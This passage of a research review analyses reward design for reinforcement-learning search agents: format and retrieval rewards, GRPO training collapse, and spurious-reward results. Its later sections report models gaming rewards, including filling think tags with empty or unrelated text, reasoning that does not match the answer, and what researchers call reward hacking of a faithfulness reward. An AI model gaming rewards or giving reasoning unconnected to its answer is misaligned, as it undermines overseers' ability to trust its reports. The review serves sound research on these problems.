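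Verma's explanation is that the components were closely linked. A rollout that searches well tends to use evidence well, but it also uses more resources. According to Verma, normalising the components separately therefore produced updates that partly cancelled each other and diluted the signal for correctness. The evidence is limited, because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. The successful baseline also used a separate method to stabilise training. Dilution should be less of a problem with only two components, correctness and format.

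### When the whole group gets the same score

Separate normalisation can't help when all the rollouts in a group have the same score for each reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this loss of training signal "advantage collapse", and reduces it in mathematics training by adding virtual scores to the group. Advantage collapse is different from training collapse, in which the model's performance breaks down, but it can make such a breakdown permanent.

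In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read documents and answer HotpotQA questions. Invalid rollouts received a reward of −2, and valid ones received their F1 score.

| Training step | Invalid rollouts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 0.430 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.033 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.000 |

By the end, every rollout scored −2. The group mean was also −2, so every advantage was zero, and the format penalty, though severe, no longer trained the model to improve its format.

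This explains why the model didn't recover, but not why the share of invalid rollouts rose from 21.1% to 90.5%. At step 50, most rollouts were valid, so many groups must have contained a valid rollout for GRPO to favour.

Dou's remedy adds a reward after each document, based on how much the document raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. Dou normalises this reward separately from F1. With this reward, the model reached an F1 of 0.518, and 12.3% of its rollouts were invalid at step 200. The experiment was small, with only two rollouts per group, and rollouts in a larger group are less likely to all have the same score.

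### Comparing the algorithms

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, REINFORCE was the most accurate of the three algorithms and PPO the least. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints the original Search-R1 results for PPO and GRPO, which are less consistent.

| Source and model | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 0.422 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
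| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 0.297 | 0.315 | 0.328 |
| Search-R1, 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | – |
| Search-R1, 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | – |
| Search-R1, 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | – |
| Search-R1, 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | – |

*Average exact match over seven test sets.*

GRPO beat PPO in five of the six comparisons, usually by about 0.01, but it did far worse than PPO on the 7-billion-parameter base model in Search-R1. The 0.004 gap between REINFORCE and GRPO on Xu and colleagues' larger model is too small to rank them.

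The algorithms differ more clearly in stability. Xu and colleagues' GRPO runs often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE trained stably. Deng and colleagues saw GRPO collapse within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models they tried. But PPO can also collapse. Xu and colleagues used it in the runs that collapsed with plain F1 and with think tags.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the average of a small group is a noisy estimate of the expected score. They didn't test this, and REINFORCE without any estimate should normally be noisier still. How the two algorithms treat low-scoring rollouts may matter more. If REINFORCE uses the exact-match score directly, as Xu and colleagues describe, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so the update makes right rollouts more likely and ignores wrong ones. GRPO makes every rollout that scores below its group's average less likely.

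This also affects format rewards. At λ_f = 0.6, the right answer in the broken layout would get +0.4 from this form of REINFORCE and −2.0 from GRPO. REINFORCE would still give the wrong answers more, at +0.6 each, but it would not directly lower the probability of the right answer.

### Why GRPO collapses in search training

Several recent explanations of the collapse also focus on what happens to good text.

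Deng and colleagues found that the model's probability of producing correct rollouts leveled off early in training and then fell, even while its reward was still increasing. They attribute this to the similarity between correct and wrong rollouts. By about step 140, roughly 60% of wrong rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout. Lowering the probability of a wrong rollout therefore also lowers the probability of text that correct rollouts share. As the model becomes less certain, the negative updates grow stronger and the decline speeds up.

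To test this more directly, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to the model separately for each of a set of questions and measured how the likelihood of the correct rollouts changed. Near the collapse, it fell on more than half of the questions. They then added a penalty for any drop in the likelihood of text whose advantage was zero or positive. Training no longer collapsed, and average exact match for the 7-billion-parameter base model was 0.480, compared with Search-R1's 0.350.

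Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, study the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model generated the rollout. GRPO multiplies each token's update by this ratio. If other updates have made a good token much less likely, the ratio approaches zero and the token's positive advantage has almost no effect. Clipping doesn't reverse this drop in probability once it has gone too far.

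To remedy this, Li and colleagues penalise such drops for tokens with positive advantages. Their 3-billion-parameter instruct model averaged 0.442, against 0.336 for Search-R1. But they also trained on F1 and allowed five search turns, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones almost throughout training. The advantages in a group add up to zero when each rollout counts once, but failed rollouts can still outweigh successful ones if they contain more tokens. They argue that this keeps pushing the model away from coherent text, with too few successful examples to counteract it.

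Wu and colleagues also found a problem with the format itself. Every rollout starts with an opening think tag, whether it succeeds or fails, so this tag gets conflicting updates. After the collapse, the model often repeated text related to the tag. Wu and colleagues put the tag into the prompt so that the model no longer had to write it and GRPO no longer trained it. This change alone let the 7-billion-parameter model complete a full pass through the training data, where ordinary GRPO had collapsed at step 58 of 205. Average F1 rose from 49.15 to 52.63, although about 7% of the outputs were still close to nonsense. Reducing the penalties on probably correct searches and balancing the positive and negative updates raised F1 to 56.70 and removed the near-nonsense outputs.

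All three explanations describe updates that lower the probability of text the model should keep, and they may describe different stages of the same process. Three different remedies have worked, but that doesn't show which problem comes first. Zhao and colleagues also cite another account, in which the model starts using a fixed template regardless of the question.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) tried simpler changes to GRPO: removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty and making the training batches more diverse. GRPO still collapsed in its multi-turn tasks. The division can make a small format bonus far too influential, but removing it doesn't reliably stabilise training.

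Training can also collapse without a format reward. The GRPO baselines of Li and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues collapsed with rewards that depended only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues' experiment with the opening think tag suggests that a required tag can contribute to collapse even when it earns no reward.

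## What format and retrieval rewards do to accuracy

A format reward can make a search agent more accurate by training it to write queries that run and to put its answer where the scoring program reads it. It can also make the agent less accurate if the model gives up long searches because they are harder to format. Jin and colleagues measured the net effect in their May 2025 study.

### The main experiment

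The study covers Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, in base and instruct versions, each trained with PPO and with GRPO. This gives twelve comparisons between an exact-match reward alone and an exact-match reward plus a format reward.

| Model | Algorithm | Outcome only | With format reward | Change | Change, single-hop sets | Change, multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | +0.086 | +0.022 | +0.134 |
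| 3B base | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | +0.070 | +0.016 | +0.111 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | +0.003 | +0.009 | −0.001 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | +0.070 | +0.063 | +0.075 |
| 14B base | PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | −0.020 | +0.003 | −0.035 |
| 14B base | GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | +0.029 | +0.037 | +0.024 |
| 3B instruct | PPO | 0.325 | 0.334 | +0.009 | +0.014 | +0.005 |
| 3B instruct | GRPO | 0.336 | 0.319 | −0.017 | −0.028 | −0.009 |
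| 7B instruct | PPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | −0.015 | −0.008 | −0.021 |
| 7B instruct | GRPO | 0.396 | 0.378 | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.012 |
| 14B instruct | PPO | 0.433 | 0.456 | +0.023 | +0.024 | +0.022 |
| 14B instruct | GRPO | 0.446 | 0.471 | +0.025 | +0.021 | +0.029 |

*Average exact match over seven test sets. The last two columns average the changes on the three single-hop and the four multi-hop sets.*

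Accuracy rose in eight comparisons and fell in four. Base models gained in five of six comparisons, and their average change was +0.040. Instruct models gained in three of six, and their average change was +0.001.

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward "consistently improves final model performance, particularly for base LLMs". The claim about base models fits the table, but "consistently" does not. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that format rewards matter "in certain scenarios".

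Their explanation is that base models follow instructions poorly and need help to call the search engine. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models fit this well. The instruct model beat the base model under both algorithms with the outcome reward alone, but the base model was ahead by about 0.06 with the format reward, so the format reward seems to have removed the base model's disadvantage. The explanation doesn't account for the instruct models' results, though. The format reward raised their accuracy under both algorithms at 14 billion parameters but lowered it in three of four comparisons at the smaller sizes.

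For the 3-billion-parameter base model, nearly all of the improvement from the format reward came on multi-hop questions. Under PPO, its score on Bamboogle rose from 0.088 to 0.323, while its three single-hop scores rose by about 0.02 each. The model trained without a format reward may have searched too little. Xu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, which also had no format reward, searched exactly once per question on every test set. Trouble with answer tags alone should have lowered the single-hop scores too. But Jin and colleagues don't give search counts for these runs, and long rollouts may also have ended more often without an answer.

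The 14-billion-parameter base model showed the reverse pattern under PPO. Its single-hop accuracy hardly changed, but it did worse on all four multi-hop sets. Perhaps the model could already search well and the format bonus led it to produce shorter, safer rollouts, but without search counts this too is a guess.

### Weighing the gains

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its score has a standard error of about 0.04, which alone adds about 0.006 to the uncertainty of the seven-set average. Scores also vary between training runs, and Jin and colleagues don't report by how much. If the format reward had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, eight or more gains out of twelve would still occur 19% of the time. The three gains of 0.07 or more are harder to attribute to noise, since no model lost more than 0.020.

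The format runs also had an advantage in tuning. For each model size, Jin and colleagues tried four format weights and kept the best, while the outcome-only runs had no such setting. Keeping the best of four runs inflates the result even if the weight makes no difference. If equally good runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of four would score about 0.01 too high on average. That would be enough to explain the gains of 0.003 and 0.009, but far too small to explain the gain of 0.086.

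The outcome-only averages for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models are identical to those in the original Search-R1 paper, so Jin and colleagues seem to have reused those results instead of training new baselines. If the two papers used different training settings, some of the apparent effect of the format reward comes from those settings.

Training collapse complicates the comparison further. Jin and colleagues trained each model for up to 600 steps, but if a run collapsed, they used the last checkpoint from before the collapse. A format reward that only kept training stable for longer would therefore seem to improve accuracy directly. This may have happened with the 7-billion-parameter base model under GRPO, which improved from 0.350 to 0.420 with the format reward. Deng and colleagues got the same model to 0.480 under GRPO by preventing the collapse, without a format reward.

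Another experiment in the May 2025 paper could either support or undermine the largest gain, depending on which reward it used, which Jin and colleagues don't say. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on random subsets of the questions. It averaged 0.384 under PPO and 0.379 under GRPO with 10,000 questions, and 0.373 and 0.377 with 1,000. If these runs included the format reward, then four more runs came close to the improved scores. If they didn't, then the outcome reward alone can reach 0.38, and the baseline of 0.303 was unusually poor. The runs more likely included the format reward, because Xu and colleagues' scores for models of this size, 0.297 to 0.328, are close to that baseline.

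### Choosing the format weight

Jin and colleagues varied the format weight, λ_f, while training the 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO. They report that training converged faster as the weight increased. A small weight had little effect on final accuracy, and a large one reduced it.

The faster convergence is difficult to interpret because it refers to the training reward. If the plotted reward includes the part for format, a larger weight raises the curve even when the model answers no better. Take a model that always uses a valid layout and is right 40% of the time:

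average reward = (1 − λ_f) × 0.4 + λ_f

This gives 0.52 at a weight of 0.2, 0.64 at 0.4, 0.76 at 0.6 and 0.88 at 0.8. Learning the tags is also much easier than learning to find answers, so a reward that depends mostly on tags will level off sooner.

Accuracy drops at large format-reward weights because, above 0.5, a wrong answer in a valid format earns more reward than a right answer in an invalid one. Jin and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the format reward.

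They also found that a weight can be too small to help, but this may not apply to GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group. Even at the best weight, 0.4, the gain for this model under PPO was only 0.003. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a large weight does harm than that a moderate one helps much.

### A reasoning model that was slow to search

Jin and colleagues also trained two models with a format reward. DeepSeek had specialised both for reasoning by distillation, which means it had trained them on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

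| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.344 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.432 | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 0.459 | 0.491 |

The smaller reasoning model rarely searched early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. It was slow to learn to search under PPO, and its training collapsed under GRPO. Jin and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, which made it hard for the model to learn the format of a search call.

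The format reward may have done little to help because the checker accepts rollouts without a search. A model used to answering by reasoning alone can think, answer, and receive the full format reward without calling the search engine. The larger reasoning model did learn to search, but it was still less accurate than the base model of the same size. Jin and colleagues suspect that it wrote worse queries.

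### Evidence from mathematics

Format rewards have also had mixed effects in mathematics, where the model has no search engine and the format matters mainly because a program has to find the answer in the model's output.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on school and competition problems. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for format. With this reward, the average score on their mathematics tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

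Zeng and colleagues then tried a reward of −1 for any response that broke the required format, for instance by not putting the final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training it became less accurate and its reasoning got much shorter. They conclude that a strict format penalty restricts exploration. A base model that rarely uses the box will solve some problems without it, and the penalty discourages those solutions.

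This penalty is much harsher than Jin and colleagues' bonus. It gives −1 for a right answer without a box, less than the 0 for a wrong answer in a box. Under Jin and colleagues' bonus, with a format weight of 0.2, a search agent still gets 0.8 for a right answer in a broken layout. The mathematics result is therefore stronger evidence against strict penalties, such as *DeepResearcher*'s, than against a small bonus.

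A base model may also learn the format without a separate reward, in which case a format reward would add little. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) rewarded only correct answers inside answer tags. With a suitable prompt, the base model was already likely to produce well-formatted responses, and it quickly learned to do so more reliably.

#### When format alone raises the score

Other experiments rewarded format regardless of whether the answer was correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response that contained an answer box. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points, nearly half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

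*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) introduces a training method that rewards format and response length instead of correctness. The paper describes correct format as necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, and as most useful early in training.

Other uninformative rewards also improve these models. Shao and colleagues found gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 24.1 from rewarding incorrect answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0 to 63.4 on the same test after 20 steps with no reward, only a training term that encourages more varied output. If a model improves under almost any training signal, its improvement under a format reward is weak evidence for the value of format.

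Later work has narrowed down where this happens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random and incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO's clipping strengthens habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. A later abstract of *Spurious Rewards* favours this explanation.
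- The model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Strong models improve under weak signals in general. Supporters of this view argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains outside the Qwen family too.

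The review considers the question open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo models. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark without these signs, random-reward training brought only a marginal gain, which the paper suggests may come from better formatting.

#### Better answers or more readable ones

A model can score higher because it solves more problems or because the scoring program recognizes more of its answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (October 2026) separated these two causes by scoring the same stored outputs in two ways. The first used programs from public code, which mostly looked for an answer box. The second used a program Lyu wrote, which accepted an answer stated either in a box or in the text.

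Lyu compared four models of about 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on mathematics, with the three base models they came from, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The main result covers only comparisons in which the public scoring programs showed a clear gain and the more flexible program could read enough of both models' answers. In those comparisons, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public programs but only 4.0 with the more flexible one, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. This share was 77% when language models read the responses instead. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the 82% to 75%.

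The base models had usually stated their answers in the text, and after training they put them in the box. Three of the four trained models came from Zeng and colleagues, whose standard reward gave no credit for format. A reward for correct answers can therefore train a model to write its answers in the form the scoring program expects, which a format reward does explicitly.

The effect varies between models and also depends on the scoring program. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it. On one set of outputs, two scoring programs that read only the box measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a public program that also reads letters in the text measured a gain of 1.0 point.

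Search agents raise the same problem, because the scoring program reads only the text between answer tags. Rescoring the rollouts with a program that also reads text outside the tags could show how much of Jin and colleagues' gains comes from putting answers where the program can read them. It would not remove every effect of format, because an agent that learns to close its search tags retrieves evidence it would otherwise have missed and gives better answers based on it.

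### Paying for evidence

The outcome reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the agent found most of the evidence or none. A retrieval reward is meant to score these cases differently. Jin and colleagues tested one such reward, a bonus λ_r given to wrong answers when the search results contain the reference answer. They kept the format reward in the runs with and without this bonus.

| Model | Algorithm | Format reward | Format reward and retrieval bonus | Change |
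|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 | −0.049 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 | +0.003 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 | −0.015 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 | −0.010 |

The bonus reduced accuracy in three of four comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse on every test set under PPO. These results use λ_r = 0.1, the best of three values that Jin and colleagues tried. Accuracy fell further at 0.3 and 0.5.

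They suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the model to write useful queries, since a good search makes a correct answer more likely. A retrieval reward that checks for the answer string may also steer the model away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

The way the bonus works suggests two more reasons. One is that it narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers, and a larger bonus narrows it further. With the 7-billion-parameter model's format weight of 0.4 and a retrieval bonus of 0.5, a wrong answer after a successful search receives a reward of 0.9, only 0.1 less than a right answer.

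The string check is also a poor measure of progress on multi-hop questions. In the example of the fragrance Curious, the first search completes an essential step by identifying Britney Spears, but it earns no reward unless a passage also contains the full answer, "McComb, Mississippi". When the answer to a question is "no", almost any passage would pass a simple substring check.

#### Credit for individual steps

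A retrieval bonus for the whole rollout doesn't show which search deserves the credit. The three step-based methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison assign this credit differently. GiGPO compares steps that different rollouts took from similar situations. IGPO rewards each turn by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO splits rollouts into branches partway through and compares the branches.

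Outcome-only training had the highest average exact match in three of five combinations of model and call format. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO each came first once. The more complicated methods changed how the agents searched but did not consistently improve exact match.

Zhao and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-8B agents 2,000 new questions with known supporting documents. At every search, they had the untrained model write a query from the same history and compared the results of the two queries.

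| | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.98 | 63.50 | 66.08 | 59.50 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Supporting documents found, trained model | 37.23 | 49.58 | 43.09 | 39.76 |
| Supporting documents found, untrained model | 41.73 | 40.00 | 43.62 | 42.55 |
| Documents already seen, trained model | 4.20 | 10.48 | 40.15 | 26.51 |
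| Documents already seen, untrained model | 7.87 | 7.64 | 36.02 | 8.66 |

*All rows except the number of searches are in per cent.*

GiGPO was the only method that made the queries better at finding supporting documents, but its agent also searched the least. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low number of searches to discounting, which gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout and so favours short rollouts. IGPO's agent searched the most, and it had already seen about 40% of what it retrieved. Outcome-only training made individual queries slightly worse than the untrained model's, but the agent repeated itself less.

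IGPO does not always lead to more searching. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it did far worse than outcome-only training, and its agent searched only once per question. Zhao and colleagues think the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to show which searches had helped, so the extra reward was mostly noise.

#### A bonus for well-judged searches

*HiPRAG* rewards the decision to search or not to search. It starts from Jin and colleagues' combination of outcome and format rewards and adds a third term:

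r = (1 − λ_f) × [right] + λ_f × [valid] + λ_p × [right] × [valid] × (share of well-judged steps)

The weight λ_p sets the size of the bonus. To detect an unnecessary search, the method gives the model the search query without any retrieved text. If a judge model finds that the resulting answer matches the conclusion the model drew after searching, the method counts the search as redundant. For a step without a search, a verifier model checks the reasoning and the conclusion. If either is wrong, the method counts the step as one where the agent should have searched.

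In the fragrance example, the agent looked up McComb's location after it had already found the answer. If the model could give that location without searching, *HiPRAG* would mark the search as redundant. With the other two searches well judged, the rollout would earn two thirds of the bonus.

Unlike the retrieval bonus, this bonus goes only to right answers in a valid layout, so it increases the reward for being right. But the model gets no information about its searches from questions it always fails.

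*HiPRAG* reports average accuracies of 65.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 67.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one, higher than those of the earlier agents in its comparison. The share of redundant searches was 2.3%, down from over 27% in earlier agents. Failures to search were harder to eliminate, and even in the best result, the agent should have searched in 29.0% of the steps where it didn't. The accuracies aren't comparable with Jin and colleagues' scores, because *HiPRAG* counts any answer that contains the reference string as correct. The comparison with earlier agents also doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, since *HiPRAG*'s agents write their rollouts in a different layout.

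#### Credit for the query that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether it matters which part of a rollout gets the credit. They built 14,000 training questions with a record of the facts and passages needed to answer each one, and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO. All runs used F1 as the outcome reward. The researchers tried three measures of retrieval progress:

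- Answer match: a retrieved document contains the final answer.
- Coverage: the share of the required facts for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages.
- Coverage with dependencies: the same share, but a fact counts only after the agent has found the facts it depends on.

They used each measure in two ways. In one, they added up to 0.25 to the score of the whole rollout, so the credit affected every token the model wrote. In the other, they did not change that score and credited only the words of the query that had made progress, after comparing it with searches at the same step in the other rollouts.

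| Measure of progress | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |

*Average F1 in per cent over 3,197 test questions. Training on the outcome alone gave 51.25.*

All six versions did better than outcome-only training. The best version, which rewarded coverage and assigned the credit to the query, improved F1 by 3.09 points. Most of the gain came from multi-hop questions, where F1 rose from 46.26 to 51.07. On single-hop questions, it rose from 56.65 to 57.88.

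Huang and colleagues then shuffled the credit among queries at the same step, keeping the total the same, so that a query could receive credit for what another had found. F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22 with coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 with answer match. The score of 50.39 is below that of outcome-only training, so crediting the wrong query can be worse than giving no credit.

The gain came mainly from questions where the rollouts had different answer scores. When Huang and colleagues applied the coverage credit only to those questions, F1 was 54.02, almost the full result. F1 was only 52.07 when they limited the credit to questions where all the rollouts had the same score, even though the outcome reward teaches the model nothing on those questions.

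On 1,200 separate questions, the agent trained with coverage credit retrieved 32.0% of the required evidence on average, compared with 27.5% for the outcome-only agent, while making only slightly more searches (2.55 against 2.45). When the two agents found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. The credit therefore seems to have made the model better at finding evidence but not at using it.

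Huang and colleagues found a modest improvement in one model and did not report the spread over repeated runs. They also used the test sets to guide decisions during development, which tends to inflate final scores.

### Why the retrieval results differ

The researchers rewarded different things, so these results need not conflict. Jin and colleagues' bonus is closest to Huang and colleagues' version of answer match that credits the whole rollout, which improved F1 by 1.41 points. The main difference between the two rewards is which answers can earn the bonus. Huang and colleagues gave it to right and wrong answers alike, so a right answer kept its full lead over a wrong one that had found the same evidence. Jin and colleagues' bonus reduced that lead.

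The starting models differed too. Jin and colleagues used base models that still had to learn how to call the search engine, whereas Huang and colleagues used an instruct model that could already write tool calls. A reward for better queries is probably more useful once the model can write queries that run. Neither group tested the other's reward on its own model, so we don't know which of these differences matters more.

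Zhao and colleagues' comparison does not contradict the gain from coverage either. Their step-based methods had to infer which searches were useful from the outcome, from similar situations or from the model's own probabilities, whereas Huang and colleagues knew which passages each question required. In Huang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, credit given to the wrong query lost most of its benefit or did harm, which shows how much this knowledge can matter. IGPO may have failed on the base model for the same reason, since the model's probabilities were a poor guide there.

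However, accurate credit takes extra annotation or computation. Coverage requires a list of supporting passages for every training question, and *HiPRAG* uses extra model calls to judge the steps. Answer match requires only the reference answer, and it gained 2.26 points when credit went to the query, compared with 3.09 for coverage. A developer without annotated evidence could therefore start by assigning credit to the query instead of the rollout, before looking for a better measure of progress.

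## How models meet the format without the substance

Jin and colleagues' format checker tests the tags in a rollout but not the text between them, so a model can earn the full format reward with think blocks unrelated to its searches or its answer. But models also write empty or irrelevant reasoning when the prompt asks for the tags and the reward doesn't depend on them, so a format reward is not always the cause of such reasoning.

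### Reasoning that doesn't match the search or the answer

Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO both on exact match alone and with a format reward as well, and the two resulting models were about equally accurate. In *Beyond Correctness*, researchers from Amazon and Pennsylvania State University compared the reasoning of these two models. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

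- Think-search: the query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding think block states or implies.
- Information-think: the think block after a search makes proper use of the retrieved passages.
- Think-answer: the last think block supports the final answer.

Think-search faithfulness was scored with a model that classifies whether one text implies another. For information-think faithfulness, Claude labelled 27,000 examples, and a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model was trained to reproduce the labels. The trained model's labels matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. Think-answer faithfulness was scored with a string check for whether the answer appears in the last think block.

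| | Exact match only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact match) | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| Think-search | 0.846 | 0.764 |
| Information-think | 0.608 | 0.363 |
| Think-answer | 0.808 | 0.150 |

*Averages over seven test sets.*

The researchers read some of the rollouts to find out why. After a search, the model trained with the format reward often wrote nothing about the passages. It only repeated what it needed to find, such as the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics, and searched again. It tended to continue until it ran out of searches and had to answer. In one example, the model wrote in its last think block only that it needed to find out who won that prize, then gave "Wilhelm Röntgen" in the answer block directly after.

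That answer is correct, and a model can have a low think-answer score without guessing. The same base model averaged only 0.276 when Jin and colleagues trained it without a search engine, so a model that scores 0.436 must take many of its answers from the passages. The passages stay in its context, and it can copy an answer from them without first writing it in a think block. However, a reader of these think blocks can't tell where the answer came from.

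Paraphrases missed by the string check don't explain the gap between the two models. On Natural Questions, the implication model gave them think-answer scores of 0.583 and 0.015. A Claude judge also scored their use of the passages differently, at 0.685 and 0.241.

The format reward could have caused this, since the checker requires a think block after every set of results and a stock sentence is an easy way to fill it. However, exact match doesn't reward meaningful reasoning either, and the comparison uses one training run for each reward. A format bonus can also favour short rollouts, so one might expect short searches, but the model's were long.

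The format reward seems less decisive in other systems. The researchers also tested Chen and colleagues' ReSearch, which gives a reward of 0.1 for correct format when an answer's F1 score is zero, and DeSA, a method from *Beyond Outcome Reward* that rewards a model first for retrieving the answer and then for giving it.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Reward for format | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
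|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | none | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | right and wrong answers | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch, base | only if F1 is zero | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| ReSearch, instruct | only if F1 is zero | 0.435 | 0.567 | 0.846 |
| DeSA | none | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

*Results on HotpotQA. A Claude judge scored information-think.*

DeSA's agent used the passages in its reasoning even less than the format-trained Search-R1 did, although its reward didn't depend on format. ReSearch's agents were at least about as faithful as the original Search-R1, and their reward did include format, although *Beyond Correctness* wrongly lists it as purely outcome-based. These systems differ in more than their rewards, so the table can't show what a small consolation reward does by itself. It does show that agents can reason unfaithfully without a format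 reward, and that some agents trained with a format reward reason fairly faithfully. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a model's reasoning can diverge from its final answer even as accuracy rises.

#### Paying for faithfulness

The researchers' remedy, VERITAS, adds faithfulness to the exact-match reward:

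r = [right] + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

They left out think-search because it was already high. Accuracy fell when they raised either weight above 0.05.

| Reward | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

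Rewarding the use of passages was enough to improve think-answer faithfulness too. Three more runs of that version averaged between 0.442 and 0.446 exact match, so its accuracy is fairly stable, but its gain over Search-R1 is small. The model that supplied this reward also graded the results, so the information-think gains may be inflated.

These runs used exact match alone for the first pass through the training data and phased in the faithfulness reward over the next half pass. When the researchers applied it from the beginning, information-think rose to 0.766 but accuracy was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking and suggest the early reward kept the model from exploring other ways to reason. Accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's, so applying the reward early only removed the improvement. None of these runs included a format reward, so we don't know whether VERITAS would restore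 the reasoning of the format-trained model.

### Think tags that multiply

A prompt can lead a model to produce empty think blocks even without a format reward. Xu and colleagues trained models with PPO, using exact match as the only reward and Search-R1's prompt, which requires think tags. Late in training, the number of think tags surged, responses grew longer, and accuracy collapsed.

In one rollout from shortly before the collapse, the model was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs. It wrote four think blocks before it searched. The first three contained "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007", and only the fourth mentioned a search. After the search, it wrote "2017" in one think block, left the next one empty, and correctly answered 2017.

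Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the number of think tags in a rollout and its reward in the period before the collapse, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. (The main text gives this period as 10 training steps and the appendix as 100.) They suggest that the model found a shortcut, in which rollouts with more tags received higher rewards and training therefore made the tags increasingly likely.

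A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in reward, and it doesn't show that the extra think tags helped. For instance, rollouts that break off early would contain few tags and also score zero. Training can still spread a useless habit if it appears mostly in successful rollouts. The comparison of a collapsing run with a stable one is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

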